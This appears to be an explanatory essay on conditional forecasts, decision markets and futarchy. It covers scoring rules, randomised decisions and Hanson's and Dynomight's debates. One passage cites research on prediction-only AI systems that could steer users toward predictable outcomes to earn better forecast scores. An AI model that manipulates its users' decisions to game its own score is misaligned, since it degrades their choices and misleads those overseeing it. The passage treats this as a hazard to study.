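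Some data on conditional markets inside a company come from the carmaker Ford, whose employees traded on whether possible new features, such as an in-car vacuum cleaner, would attract enough interest from focus groups. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, found that the prices were too optimistic. Features that traded below their starting price never reached the required level of interest, and traders didn't seem to expect this. The working paper says that Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group. But according to a passage from the published version, quoted in the forum post *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, Ford later told the researchers that it had not shown some of them and may have cancelled the trades on those.

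The forum post suggests that traders expected Ford to test only promising features, so they priced each one as if Ford had already thought it worth testing. That would be the same selection effect as in the supplier example. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz also found an optimistic bias in Google's internal markets, which were not conditional on a test, so Ford's employees may instead have been hopeful about their own products.

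### When a correct conditional forecast exists

In these examples, the forecast doesn't affect the action. If it does, there may be no correct forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, study performative predictions, which change the outcomes they are about. In their simplified example, policymakers order social distancing if and only if a forecaster puts the probability of many Covid-19 cases above one half. There will certainly be few cases with distancing and many without it. A forecast above one half therefore makes the true probability of many cases zero, and any other forecast makes it one, so no forecast can match the true probability.

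She can avoid this by giving two conditional forecasts, 100 per cent without distancing and 0 per cent with it. The policymakers read these and order distancing. Both forecasts are correct, and would have been whatever the policymakers had done.

Boeken and colleagues prove a general condition using a diagram with an arrow from each factor to everything it directly affects. A correct conditional forecast exists in every model that fits the diagram if and only if conditioning on the action blocks every path between the forecast and the outcome (d-separation). The probability of the outcome given the action is then the same whatever the forecaster said. In the Covid example, the forecast affects cases only through the policy, so the condition holds. It would fail if a frightening forecast also made people stay at home without being told to.

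It can also fail if the action and the outcome share a hidden cause. Suppose an expert forecasts what share of the suppliers paid in advance will miss a delivery. The company always pays suppliers in advance when they are short of cash, and it pays all the others in advance too if the forecast is above 25 per cent, which it takes as a sign of general trouble. After any forecast above 25 per cent, everyone is paid in advance and only 14.4 per cent miss a delivery. After any lower forecast, or one of exactly 25 per cent, only those short of cash are paid in advance and 40 per cent of them miss one, so no forecast is correct. If the company reversed its rule and paid everyone in advance only after a forecast of 25 per cent or less, both 14.4 and 40 per cent would be correct.

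The forecast changes which suppliers the company pays in advance. Among those it pays, the share that are short of cash depends on the forecast, so conditioning on payment doesn't block the path from the forecast to the outcome. Boeken and colleagues rule out hidden common causes in their main results. They extend the results to cases with background facts that the forecaster can observe, by conditioning on those facts as well as on the action.

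Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, it may not describe the effect of the action. If the purchasing department never looked at the expert's forecasts, 29 per cent would be a correct forecast for suppliers paid in advance but still the wrong number to use in deciding whom to pay.

### Settling on randomised cases

The most reliable remedy is to decide some cases at random and score only those. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On a roll of 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the principal decides however she likes, and may follow the forecasts. On a 20, the bets count and she decides by tossing a coin. Advance payment is then equally likely whether the supplier is sound or short of cash, so the expert's best reports are now 14.4 and 18 per cent.

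Randomising a few decisions isn't enough if all of them are scored. If the company tossed a coin for one supplier in twenty but scored every forecast, the best reports would be 27.9 and 12.3 per cent, compared with 29.3 and 12.1 before. The forum post about Ford makes the same objection to markets that randomise only a small share of decisions.

Each forecast now counts only one time in forty, so the expert has less reason to work hard on it. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes markets on whether scientific findings will hold up when someone repeats the study. The organisers choose which studies to repeat at random, because traders would otherwise guess which ones would be chosen and neglect the rest. In the simplest version of the design, each study has a 5 per cent chance of selection. To make up for the weaker incentive, the market multiplies payoffs on the selected studies by 20. This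 correction is called inverse-probability weighting, and the auditor used it when she counted each confirmed on-time supplier ten times.

Making decisions at random can do harm, for example if NATO tossed a coin to decide whether to impose a no-fly zone. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson points out that cancelling a change at random usually does less harm than imposing one at random. He suggests randomly rejecting about 5 per cent of the changes that a decision-maker would otherwise have adopted. This should give good estimates of what happens without a change, though he notes that estimates for the adopted changes may still be biased.

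In the supplier example, the company could cancel 5 per cent of the advance payments it was about to make and score the "no payment" forecast only on the suppliers affected. Two-thirds of these suppliers are short of cash, so the expert would report 36.7 per cent. The auditor can compare this with the 29.3 per cent for suppliers paid in advance, because the same share of them are short of cash. She can then tell that the company's existing advance payments are worthwhile, but not what would happen if it paid every supplier in advance.

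### Sharing information and deciding quickly

If the auditor can't randomise, she can tell the expert what the purchasing department knows. He will then report 40 per cent with advance payment and 50 per cent without it for a supplier short of cash, and 8 and 10 per cent for a financially sound one. In a market, Hanson recommends either publishing the decision-maker's information or letting people who have it trade.

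She could also ask for a forecast in each case and combine the answers herself. Anders does this for the election. The probability of a strike if Clinton wins is 1/2 with Kim in power and 0 with him gone. Weighting these by the chances of each gives

(4/7)·(1/2) + (3/7)·0 = 2/7,

which is the causal answer, and the sum for Bush is the same. But the number of forecasts doubles with every yes-or-no fact she includes. Ten such facts and two actions would need 2,048 forecasts, and all but one would be void. A commenter on the post replied that far fewer may be enough if most of the facts don't affect one another directly.

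Choosing the facts is also hard. As Dynomight says, she needs to include everything that influences both the action and the outcome, and nothing that results from the action. If she asked for one forecast if the supplier bought its materials on time and another if it didn't, she would hide much of the benefit of advance payment, which works by helping suppliers buy materials.

Deciding right after the forecast leaves no time for new information to come out in between. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson says the bias arises when the decision may use information that comes out after traders set prices. He recommends announcing the decision just before it happens, so that traders don't expect it to depend on later news. If the date is uncertain, the principal can hold a new market before each possible date and include waiting as an option.

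Anders agrees that the bias should shrink as the decision gets closer. Once everyone knows whether Kim has fallen, he is no longer a confounder. But some information comes out only through the decision itself. Suppose there is a referendum on a 70 per cent income tax on the day that Bernie Sanders is running for president. Even if he has no influence on the referendum, the tax passing suggests that many of his supporters turned out. Nobody can know this until the voting is over, so a forecast conditional on the tax passing will put his chance of winning higher.

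Deciding soon after the forecast also doesn't help if the decision-maker already has information that the expert lacks. If the purchasing department has seen the supplier's accounts and decides a minute after the forecast, the expert's best report for advance payment is still 29 per cent. The auditor needs the expert to have that information too.

### Asking about a random assignment

She could instead ask the expert to predict the result of an experiment. The company would toss a coin for each of 200 suppliers to decide whether to pay that supplier in advance, and the expert would forecast the rate of missed deliveries in each group. Both groups would exist, so she could score both forecasts.

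An experiment on this scale may cost more than the answer is worth, but forecasts could help choose which experiments to run. Dynomight proposes collecting a hundred ideas for large trials and opening a market on the result of each. A funder would run a random 5 per cent of them and pay the traders who predicted those results correctly. It would refund the bets on the rest and use the prices in those markets to choose more trials to fund. The funder has to choose the first trials at random because, if it chose trials it had private reasons to think would succeed, traders would allow for that in their forecasts.

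Asking the expert to imagine a coin toss makes the question clearer, but his answer can't be checked unless someone actually tosses the coin, and a country can't choose its president by coin toss. For elections, Hanson has suggested bets that count only if the vote is very close, when the winner is nearly a matter of chance. Dynomight objects that a close result may itself have effects. If one candidate would contest a narrow defeat and riots would follow, the market could make the other candidate look dangerous, even though she would be the safer choice after a clear win.

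### When the forecasts are all the decision-maker knows

Hanson's more general reply is that conditional and causal estimates differ only if the decision-maker uses information that the forecasts don't reflect. He illustrates this with a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. Traders know only a range of possible share prices with and without her, while the decision depends on the actual values. The price conditional on dismissal therefore reflects only the cases in which the company would dismiss her. The conditional prices favour keeping her, even though the traders' best information favours dismissal. Hanson built this example as a worst case and considers such reversals rare, because most of the other patterns he tried did not produce one.

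His reply is clearly right for a single expert whose forecasts alone determine the action. Suppose the company commits to paying a supplier in advance whenever the expert's forecast with advance payment is lower than his forecast without it. The expert knows what he has reported, so he knows what the company will do and learns nothing about the supplier from its action. His conditional probabilities therefore equal his causal ones, 14.4 and 18 per cent. The same holds if the rule also includes a coin toss unrelated to the supplier.

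The company must keep to its commitment. If a manager can step in when a supplier looks unreliable, the expert will adjust the forecast for what the manager may have seen. The company must also either ignore what its purchasing department knows or give that information to the expert first. Anders adds that only one market can determine a decision in this way, although the outcome that market predicts can combine several goals.

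When there are many traders, one who bets early may still learn from the final decision what the others knew. How much this matters was a central issue in the 2025 and 2026 dispute over letting markets make decisions. A single expert doesn't have this problem, but the company will score only one of his two forecasts, and he can choose which one through what he reports.

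## Scoring forecasts that determine the action

In the advance-payment example, the expert has no reason to abuse his control over which forecast the company scores, because paying in advance is better for the company and also gives him the lower expected loss. He puts the chance of a missed delivery at 14.4 per cent with advance payment and 18 per cent without it, so his expected Brier loss from reporting honestly, p(1 − p), is 0.123 if the company pays in advance and 0.148 if it doesn't.

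The forecaster's interests conflict with the company's when an order is running late. The company can send engineers to help the supplier (action A) or threaten to cancel the contract (action B), and it will do whichever he says is more likely to get the order delivered on time. He believes that A would succeed with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1. If he reports these probabilities, the company chooses A and his expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If he reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the company chooses B and his expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. His expected loss is lower when he misleads the company into choosing the action that will probably fail, because he is more certain of its outcome.

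### Steering towards the predictable action

The lie about A doesn't hurt his score, because the company never takes A and so never scores that forecast. His forecast for B is honest. Across a hundred such orders, the company would threaten a hundred suppliers and about ten would deliver on time, as he forecast. If the company checked his record, it would find him perfectly calibrated, even though sending engineers would have saved about sixty of the orders.

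Boeken and colleagues give a similar example with traffic. If jams are hard to predict on one road and easy on another, a forecaster can predict a terrible jam on the first. Drivers then take the second road, where her forecast is accurate, and nobody finds out how bad traffic on the first would have been.

Let a and b be the expert's probabilities of success for the better and the worse action. By steering the company to the worse one, he reduces his expected Brier loss by

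a(1 − a) − b(1 − b) = (a − b)(1 − a − b).

This is positive whenever the two probabilities add up to less than 1. In the advance-payment example, the probabilities of an on-time delivery were 0.856 and 0.82, which add up to more than 1, so he told the truth. The company is in most danger when all its options are likely to fail, which may be when it calls in an expert.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). In their example, which Hudson retells in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), the logarithmic score is used and two actions have success probabilities of 50 and 25 per cent. An honest expert expects a score of −0.69. If he reports 20 per cent for the better action, the decision maker chooses the other one, and the expert expects −0.56.

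Hudson considers AI systems that only make predictions, which some researchers have proposed as a safer alternative to systems that act on their own. Such a system might steer its users if it searches for the forecast with the highest expected score, or if developers keep whichever of many systems scores best. A system trained only on historical data, where its forecasts could not affect outcomes, might also start to steer users once its forecasts can.

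### A bonus for success

A decision rule is a principal's announced method for choosing an action based on forecasts. Othman and Sandholm studied the rule in this example, which takes the action with the highest forecast chance of success. They looked for what they called a quasi-strictly proper scoring rule, under which the expert does best only if he is honest about the action the company takes, and gains nothing by lying about the others.

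Their impossibility theorem, as Hudson states it, is that no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper with this decision rule. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, so a forecast that gives success a 90 per cent chance scores the same when the action succeeds as a forecast of 10 per cent does when it fails. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both symmetric.

The late order shows why no symmetric strictly proper rule can work, however large the payments. Let G(p) be the score that an honest expert expects when the action taken has probability p of success. G is symmetric and strictly convex, so G(0.6) equals G(0.4), and the curve rises from its lowest point at one half towards both ends. G(0.1) is therefore higher than G(0.4), and so higher than G(0.6), which means the expert prefers B.

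For him to prefer A, G has to rise all the way from 0 to 1. Othman and Sandholm constructed a rule for which G(p) = p². It pays 2r − r² if the action succeeds and −r² if it fails, where r is the forecast for the action taken. Since 2r − r² = 1 − (1 − r)², this is just the Brier score, with its sign reversed, plus a bonus of 1 for success. An expert who reports r for an action that he believes has probability p expects

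p² − (r − p)².

He expects 0.36 if he is honest about the late order, and at most 0.01 if he steers the company to B.

*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) summarises the 2010 theorem as showing that nobody can use a single expert's predictions to take the best available action with certainty. The success bonus makes this possible when there are two outcomes, so the theorem needs the qualifier "symmetric".

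The bonus requires the company to say in advance what counts as success. That is easy for an on-time delivery and harder when an action could have many outcomes. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) extends the construction to more than two outcomes, but the principal must then assign a value to every outcome. Hudson regards this as a serious drawback when the expert is a powerful AI, because people find it very difficult to specify everything they care about. A symmetric rule can score accuracy without anyone having to specify which outcomes they want.

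The bonus also gives the expert no reason to be honest about B, because he can report any probability below 0.6 for it and expect the same pay. The company learns which action is best and how likely it is to succeed, but not how much better it is than the alternative. That difference matters if sending engineers costs £50,000 and a threat costs nothing.

If the expert believes that the two actions are tied, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, he can report 40 per cent for one, have the company take the other, and lose nothing. Othman and Sandholm's original definition ruled out this kind of misreport, although their scoring rule allows it. Chen and Kash therefore require strict honesty only about actions that the company might take after hearing the report.

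### Why every action needs a chance

A company that wants honest forecasts for both actions has to be prepared to take either one. Suppose two experts both give A a 60 per cent chance of success, but one gives B a 10 per cent chance and the other gives it 50. The company would take A after either honest report, so B would never be tested. Because the experts agree about A, they would both expect the same payment for any given report. If the first expert strictly preferred his own report to the second's, the second would also prefer the first's report, so no scoring rule can give both of them a strict reason to be honest.

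A decision rule has full support if it gives every action some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts are. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) prove in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that without full support, no scoring rule can both make honesty about every action the expert's only best report and leave the expert with no interest in which action the principal favours.

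They find a narrow exception for a single expert whose report determines the decision. The principal may rule out an action after certain forecasts, but only if some forecasts arbitrarily close to those would still leave every action with a positive probability of being chosen. For instance, she can't adopt a rule that excludes every action whose forecast is below 5 per cent.

### Dividing by the probability of the action

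Giving every action some chance of being taken doesn't by itself make the expert honest. Suppose the company takes the action with the higher forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other action 10 per cent of the time, and scores the forecast for the chosen action with the ordinary Brier loss. An honest expert expects to lose 0.9 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.225. If he reports 0.05 for A, he expects to lose only 0.135.

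He can do better still by reporting about 0.15 for both actions, slightly higher for B, which reduces his expected loss to 0.128. He is now lying even about the action the company will probably take. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that, with an ordinary scoring rule, the report with the lowest expected loss can be false about the actions taken, even if every action always has some chance of being taken.

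More randomness would eventually make honest reporting the expert's best strategy, but with these beliefs the company would have to take the less favoured action about 32 per cent of the time. If the expert's probabilities were 20 and 10 per cent, the company would have to do so 48 per cent of the time, and would hardly be using the forecasts.

The remedy is to divide each score by the probability of the action taken. This is inverse-probability weighting, the correction that *Replication Markets* applies to studies chosen at random. Write pₐ for the expert's true belief about action a, rₐ for his report, and dₐ for the probability that the company takes the action. Using the Brier loss, he expects to lose

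Σₐ dₐ · (1/dₐ) · [pₐ(1 − pₐ) + (rₐ − pₐ)²] = Σₐ [pₐ(1 − pₐ) + (rₐ − pₐ)²].

The probabilities dₐ cancel, so he gains nothing by changing them. He can still affect the squared error for each action, but that error is zero only if he is honest about that action. The same argument works for any strictly proper rule.

In the example, an honest expert expects to lose 0.9 × (0.24/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09/0.1) = 0.33. If the company favoured B instead, the 0.9 and 0.1 would swap and the total would still be 0.33. Reporting 0.05 for A adds a squared error of 0.55², or about 0.30, to the expected loss.

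| How the company decides and scores | Expected loss from truth | Expected loss from reporting 0.05 for A |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the favourite, plain Brier loss | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Takes the favourite 90% of the time, plain Brier loss | 0.225 | 0.135 |
| Takes the favourite 90% of the time, loss divided by probability | 0.33 | 0.63 |

Chen and colleagues compare the principal to an overworked teaching assistant who marks one randomly chosen question on each exam paper and divides its mark by the probability of choosing it. But the assistant loses little by drawing a bad question, while the principal has to carry out whatever action it draws.

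### All the rules that work

Chen and Kash describe every proper scoring rule for a single expert whose forecasts feed into a decision. As in the ordinary theory, each comes from a convex function, but now G depends on the forecasts for all the actions at once. Write r for the whole set of forecasts, Gⱼ(r) for the slope of G as the forecast for action j changes, and x = 1 if the action taken succeeds. With two outcomes, the payment after action a is

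G(r) − Σⱼ rⱼGⱼ(r) + x·Gₐ(r)/dₐ,

apart from side payments that average out to zero over the choice of action. This is the earlier tangent formula with one change, which is that the part depending on the outcome is divided by the probability of the action. The rule is strictly proper if G is strictly convex. There is one further condition. The slope for an action must be zero whenever the company is certain not to take it, because a forecast that nobody will test can't be allowed to affect the expert's pay. If the decision rule has full support, this condition never comes into play. Frongillo and Kash treat the result as a special case of their general theorem on truthful reporting.

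In one of Chen and Kash's examples of the formula, the principal takes each action with a probability proportional to its forecast chance of success. She pays 2Σrⱼ − Σrⱼ² if the action succeeds and −Σrⱼ² if it fails. For the late order, she would choose A with probability 6/7 and pay an honest expert 1.03 for success and −0.37 for failure. The expert maximizes his expected payment only by reporting honestly on both actions. No payment becomes very large, because an action is unlikely only when its forecast is low, and the low forecast offsets the effect of the low probability.

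But this decision rule makes poor use of good advice. It gives the late order a 53 per cent chance of arriving on time, compared with 60 per cent if the company always chose A. With ten alternatives like B, the company would choose A only 37.5 per cent of the time, and the order's chance of arriving on time would fall to 29 per cent. The rule also falls under the narrow exception, because under it the company never takes an action with a forecast of exactly zero.

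### What randomising costs

Taking B one time in ten lowers the chance of an on-time delivery from 0.6 to 0.55. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the company would do otherwise. The chance would be 0.35 if it tossed a coin between the two actions, and 0.1 if it trusted an expert paid by the plain Brier score, which is worse than having no expert.

The company can reduce the loss by making B rarer, but the scores then become larger and more erratic. The table shows this for an honest expert, whose expected loss is 0.33 in every row.

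| Chance of taking B | Chance of success | Largest possible Brier loss | Standard deviation of his loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 0.595 | 100 | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.5995 | 1,000 | 8.1 |

With a 0.1 per cent chance, the company gives up almost nothing, but nearly all the expert's incentive to be honest about B comes from one decision in a thousand. The theory assumes that he is risk-neutral, which is harder to believe when his pay depends mostly on chance.

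Few experts will agree to be charged 100, so the company may prefer to subtract the Brier loss from 1, divide by the probability of the action, and pay the expert the result. The expert then never owes anything, but the company may have to pay up to 10 if B had a 10 per cent chance of being chosen. The company's average bill also rises, because it is the same as if every forecast were scored. An honest expert earns an average of 0.76 for A and 0.91 for B, or 1.67 in total, compared with 0.76 if the company paid for A alone. With a hundred possible actions, the company would in effect pay for a hundred forecasts per decision.

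A fixed budget therefore limits how small the probability of choosing any action can be. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues divide the largest payment an action could require, before weighting, by the budget to get the smallest probability allowed. If the company can pay at most 20 and the unweighted payment is at most 1, every action needs a probability of at least 5 per cent. With ten possible actions, the best one can then be chosen with a probability of at most 55 per cent. With more than twenty, no decision rule fits the budget.

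She could also scale all the payments down. If the company multiplies them by 0.1, it pays the ordinary score after B and a ninth of it after A. The expert still does best by being honest, but he now has little reason to work hard on the forecast for A, which is usually the one that matters. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that would pass the risk of large payments to a risk-neutral third party, who would have to be willing to bear it.

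Rare actions also slow down learning. Hudson points out that a developer who trains an AI this way needs more data as the probabilities of the actions shrink. If the AI reports 30 per cent for B instead of 10, its expected loss rises by 0.04. That extra loss reaches twice its standard error after about 40 trials of B, which take about 400 decisions if B has a 10 per cent chance of being chosen, 4,000 if it has 1 per cent, and 40,000 if it has 0.1 per cent.

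Finally, the company has to know the probabilities it divides by. This is easy if it picks the action using a random number from a computer, but Hudson notes that people may not know the exact probability they give to each action. A manager who means to "try the other option now and then" has no figure to divide by. According to Boeken and colleagues, a principal needs only an unbiased estimate of the weights, but it is unclear whether such an estimate exists.

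They suggest another method for decisions that come up repeatedly. The expert's temptation to steer comes from the p(1 − p) part of the Brier loss. If the company takes the same action on n similar orders and a share f of them arrive on time, it can charge him

(r − f)² − f(1 − f)/(n − 1).

On average this charge equals (r − p)², the squared error of his forecast alone, so he no longer gains anything by steering the company towards a predictable action. If the company takes the less favoured action on a tenth of its orders and averages the charge over all of them, his expected charge is zero if he reports honestly and 0.03 if he reports 0.05 for A. The company doesn't need to know any probabilities or make large payments, but it has to take each action at least twice, and the orders have to be similar enough that one forecast applies to all of them.

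### Would the company go through with it?

All of this assumes that when the draw selects B, the company will threaten a supplier it believes it should be helping. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* questions this assumption in its own proposal. It gives the example of a project manager who must be willing to hire the slower of two developers, and concludes that this is "simply not credible behavior". Hudson agrees that people often can't commit to a sufficiently bad action.

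Once the expert has reported, the company is tempted to ignore the draw, because it already has his honest forecasts and ignoring the draw would raise the chance of an on-time delivery from 10 to 60 per cent. Holding the draw in front of witnesses proves that it was fair, but doesn't make the company act on it. A contract could, if breaking it cost the company more than half the value of an on-time delivery. The company could also give the decision to someone with no stake in the order.

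An expert who doubts the company may go back to lying. Suppose it announces a 10 per cent chance of taking the less favoured action and weights its scores accordingly, but he thinks it may take the favourite even when the draw selects the other action. With beliefs of 60 and 10 per cent, honesty is his best choice if he thinks the company is at least about 50 per cent likely to obey the draw. With beliefs of 20 and 10 per cent, he needs to be about 94 per cent sure. When two actions are close, he can reverse their order with a small lie that lowers his expected score only slightly even if the company tests it, so slight doubts are enough to tempt him.

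The expert's incentives depend on how he believes the company will score him. Chen and colleagues note that a principal can read the forecasts first and then choose any probabilities for the actions, as long as every action has some chance and she divides each score by the probability she gave the chosen action. A company might bluff by promising to draw an action at random and then always taking the favourite. But if the draw should pick another action 10 per cent of the time, there is only a 4 per cent chance of this never happening in thirty decisions, so an expert who follows the company's record would soon become suspicious.

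A promise to randomise is easiest to believe when mistakes do little harm and decisions are frequent. A company that handles thousands of small orders can tolerate mishandling some of them, and may already be experimenting to find out what works. If it has one order that could bankrupt it, nobody will believe that it would take the worse action because a random draw selected it. Some schemes avoid randomising by having the expert recommend an action or compete with a second expert.

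The company could instead promise to randomise only among reasonable actions. This is safe if it draws up the list without consulting the expert, for example by leaving out anything illegal. If the list depends on his forecasts, he has a new reason to misreport them. Suppose the company refuses to take any action with a forecast below 5 per cent. If it charges him weighted losses, he can report 4 per cent for A, which leaves B as the only option and reduces his expected loss from 0.33 to 0.09. If it pays him 1 minus the loss, he earns more when more actions stay on the list, so he will report 5 per cent for an action he thinks has a 2 per cent chance. The company therefore can't rely on forecasts it pays for in this way to decide which actions are too dangerous to try.

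## Running a decision market

A company with a late order may want to hear from everyone who knows something about the supplier. Paying each of them a full score would be expensive, and the company would often pay several people for the same information. Hanson's market scoring rule pays each person only for improving on the previous forecast.

### Paying for the improvement

The company posts a starting forecast, say a 50 per cent chance that the order will arrive on time. Anyone may replace the current forecast with a new one. The company later pays that person the new forecast's score minus the old one's. Suppose one trader lowers the forecast to 40 per cent, a second raises it to 60, and the company uses the Brier payment, 1 − (r − x)². If the order arrives on time, the first trader owes 0.11 and the second receives 0.20. If it doesn't, the first receives 0.09 and the second owes 0.20.

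The scores in between cancel, so the company pays only the last forecast's score minus the first's. If the first forecast is 50 per cent, the company can lose at most 0.25, however many people trade.

A trader can't change the score of the forecast he replaces, so under a strictly proper rule, honest reporting is still his best strategy for any single trade. Chen and colleagues call this myopic incentive compatibility. Someone who trades more than once may do better by misleading other traders first and correcting the price later.

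A decision market runs a separate prediction market for each action. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a manager will hire whichever of two developers has the better forecast of finishing on time. The markets give developer A a 60 per cent chance and developer B 80 per cent. A trader agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70 per cent. If he trades honestly, the manager hires B, and the trader earns nothing for what he knows about A. If he raises A's price to 70 per cent and pushes B's below that, the manager hires A, his false trade on B is void, and he expects to gain 0.01 under the Brier rule.

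A bonus for success kept a single expert from steering the company to the wrong action. It doesn't help in a decision market, where each trader is paid the new score minus the old one, because the bonus is part of both scores and cancels out. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule makes traders honest if the company always takes the action the market favours.

### Scaling the payouts

Chen and colleagues solve this as they do for a single expert, with full support and inverse-probability weighting. The trader then expects to earn the sum of his improvements across all the markets, whichever action the company favours. Pushing developer B's price from 80 to 69 per cent now loses him 0.0121 on average and gains him nothing, because he expects the 0.01 for his forecast of A either way. He doesn't need to know the actions' final probabilities, which may depend on later trades, as long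 as he trusts that every action has some chance of being chosen.

The company can set the probabilities after trading closes, using the same budget rule. Suppose the markets on whether the late order arrives on time start at 50 per cent and close at 60 if the company sends engineers and 10 if it threatens to cancel. Before weighting, the company could owe at most 0.09 on the engineers and 0.24 on the threat. With a budget of 2, it must give the engineers a probability of at least 4.5 per cent and the threat at least 12 per cent. It gives the remaining probability to sending engineers, for a total of 88 per cent, and the order then has a 54 per cent chance of arriving on time. A budget of 10 would raise that chance to 58.8 per cent.

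Traders also need enough money to cover their losses. Suppose a trader moved the price of the threat from 50 to 10 per cent, and the company then made the threat and it worked. The trader would owe 0.56 before weighting. If the company had a 12 per cent chance of making the threat, weighting would raise the debt to 4.67, which the trader couldn't have known when trading.

### Contracts instead of scores

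In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) redesign the decision market around contracts, which people who bet on prediction markets are used to buying. Each contract pays $1 divided by the probability of a particular action, but only if the company takes that action and a particular outcome follows. If the company takes another action, the buyer gets no refund.

For example, a contract that the threat will succeed might cost 10 cents. If the company makes the threat with probability 0.1, the contract pays $10 if the threat is made and works. A trader who gives the threat a 10 per cent chance of working expects a payout of 0.1 × 0.1 × $10, or 10 cents, which equals the price.

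A trader who only buys can't lose more than he paid, so the company doesn't have to collect debts from traders, but it takes on more risk. In Wang and Pfeiffer's numerical example, which uses a logarithmic rule, a trader moves one action's forecast from 50 to 88 per cent and another's from 50 to 27 per cent. If the company takes the first action with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, the largest possible losses are as follows.

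| Design | Trader's largest loss | Company's largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted scores | 6.20 | 3.80 |
| Trader buys contracts | 2.05 | 7.95 |
| Trader sells contracts to the company | 9.05 | 0.95 |

All three designs give the trader the same expected payment for the same forecast. They differ in who has to provide the money when the company takes an unlikely action.

When traders buy contracts, the company can't cap its loss in advance. A trader can buy equal numbers of contracts on success and failure for the same action. This doesn't move the forecast, but it is a bet that the company will draw that action. For an action with a 10 per cent chance of being drawn, 1,000 such pairs cost $1,000 and pay $10,000 if the company takes it. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take the other side of these bets.

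### Futarchy and the two coins

Hanson has proposed governing by decision markets, a system he calls futarchy. Voters would choose the goal, such as a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt the policy with the best market forecast for that goal. Most versions take the option with the highest price, without randomising, and refund the bets on the rest.

In 2025 Dynomight argued that these prices don't measure the effects of the options even when the market alone decides. A trader's bet counts only if the option she bet on wins, and that option is more likely to win if someone discovers something good about it. She should therefore bid as if such a discovery were more likely than she thinks.

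Dynomight illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 per cent chance that this is heads. The organiser will flip the coin with the higher price and, if it lands heads, pay $1 for each of its contracts. Coin A is the better choice, but people may learn which way B lands before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price will jump and its contracts will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A, and B's buyers will get their money back.

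Let k be the chance that B's nature comes out in time, and suppose traders expect B to win if it doesn't. B's contracts then count with probability 0.59k + (1 − k), and they pay $1 with probability 0.59. The fair price is

0.59 / (1 − 0.41k).

| Chance that B's nature comes out in time | Fair price of B |
|---|---|
| 0% | $0.59 |
| 5% | $0.60 |
| 10% | $0.62 |
| 50% | $0.74 |
| 100% | $1.00 |

B overtakes A once k passes about 4 per cent.

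Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this as a real market in which B's nature would be revealed 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter, B's price soon rose to 90 per cent. Another user tried to correct the gap by opening more markets on the coins, but it remained. The formula gives $1 because k is 1. A price of 90 cents would be fair if traders thought there was about a 14 per cent chance that the organiser would flip the wrong coin after B's nature was revealed.

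Anyone who acted on the prices before then would have chosen the worse coin. The market's final choice was sound, as Dynomight acknowledged. Waiting for the information and then picking the right coin gives an 84 per cent chance of heads, compared with 60 per cent for always flipping A.

Dynomight then described a version in which the final choice can be wrong too. Each day, the market is as likely to close as people are to learn which kind of coin B is, so k is one half and B trades at 74 cents. Half the time, the market closes with B ahead before anyone learns which kind it is. With these coins, wrongly choosing B lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But a trick coin with a 45 per cent chance of being the always-heads kind would have a fair price of 62 cents, so it would also trade above coin A.

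### What the replies settle

Hanson agrees that prices in both versions are badly biased, but attributes this to the delay between pricing and decision, as he does for conditional forecasts in general. If traders know the decision date, then just before it k is close to zero and B's fair price returns to about 59 cents. If the date is uncertain and the market also offers the option of waiting, as Hanson proposes, A would trade at 60 cents and B at 59. Waiting would trade at 84 cents if it cost nothing and B's nature was sure to be revealed.

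*Decision Selection Bias* also recommends measuring prices over a short, announced period and paying more for information just before it starts. Traders would then have less reason to hold back news until the period begins. However, a short period makes manipulation easier, because a manipulator needs to hold the price up for less time.

The information may also come from other traders. Early on, a buyer of B can hope that someone better informed will correct her if she is wrong. In the last minute she can't, and her own purchase may put B ahead. The market's final choice is therefore more reliable than its earlier prices. The price of the losing option remains hard to interpret. Its contracts will count only if somebody discovers something good about it, so even people who think it is a bad idea can buy them with almost no risk.

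The Manifold newsletter calls the coin market artificial, partly because real policies don't come with exact odds or a scheduled revelation. Traders don't need exact odds, since each can put her own beliefs into the formula. The timing matters more, and any market that stays open for weeks while people investigate a policy will have a k well above zero.

The newsletter also reports a success for futarchy. A user called Tumbles played rock-paper-scissors against Manifold, locking in each move before opening markets on the three replies. The site played the reply with the highest price and won the best-of-seven match 4–3. A player choosing at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is very weak evidence for futarchy.

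### Is futarchy parasitic?

The forum post that discussed Ford's markets argues that traders can create the bias without outside information. Its example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in New York as a monument to prosperity. The bull would waste money, but if traders expect the market to approve it only in good times, a bet conditional on approval becomes a bet on good times.

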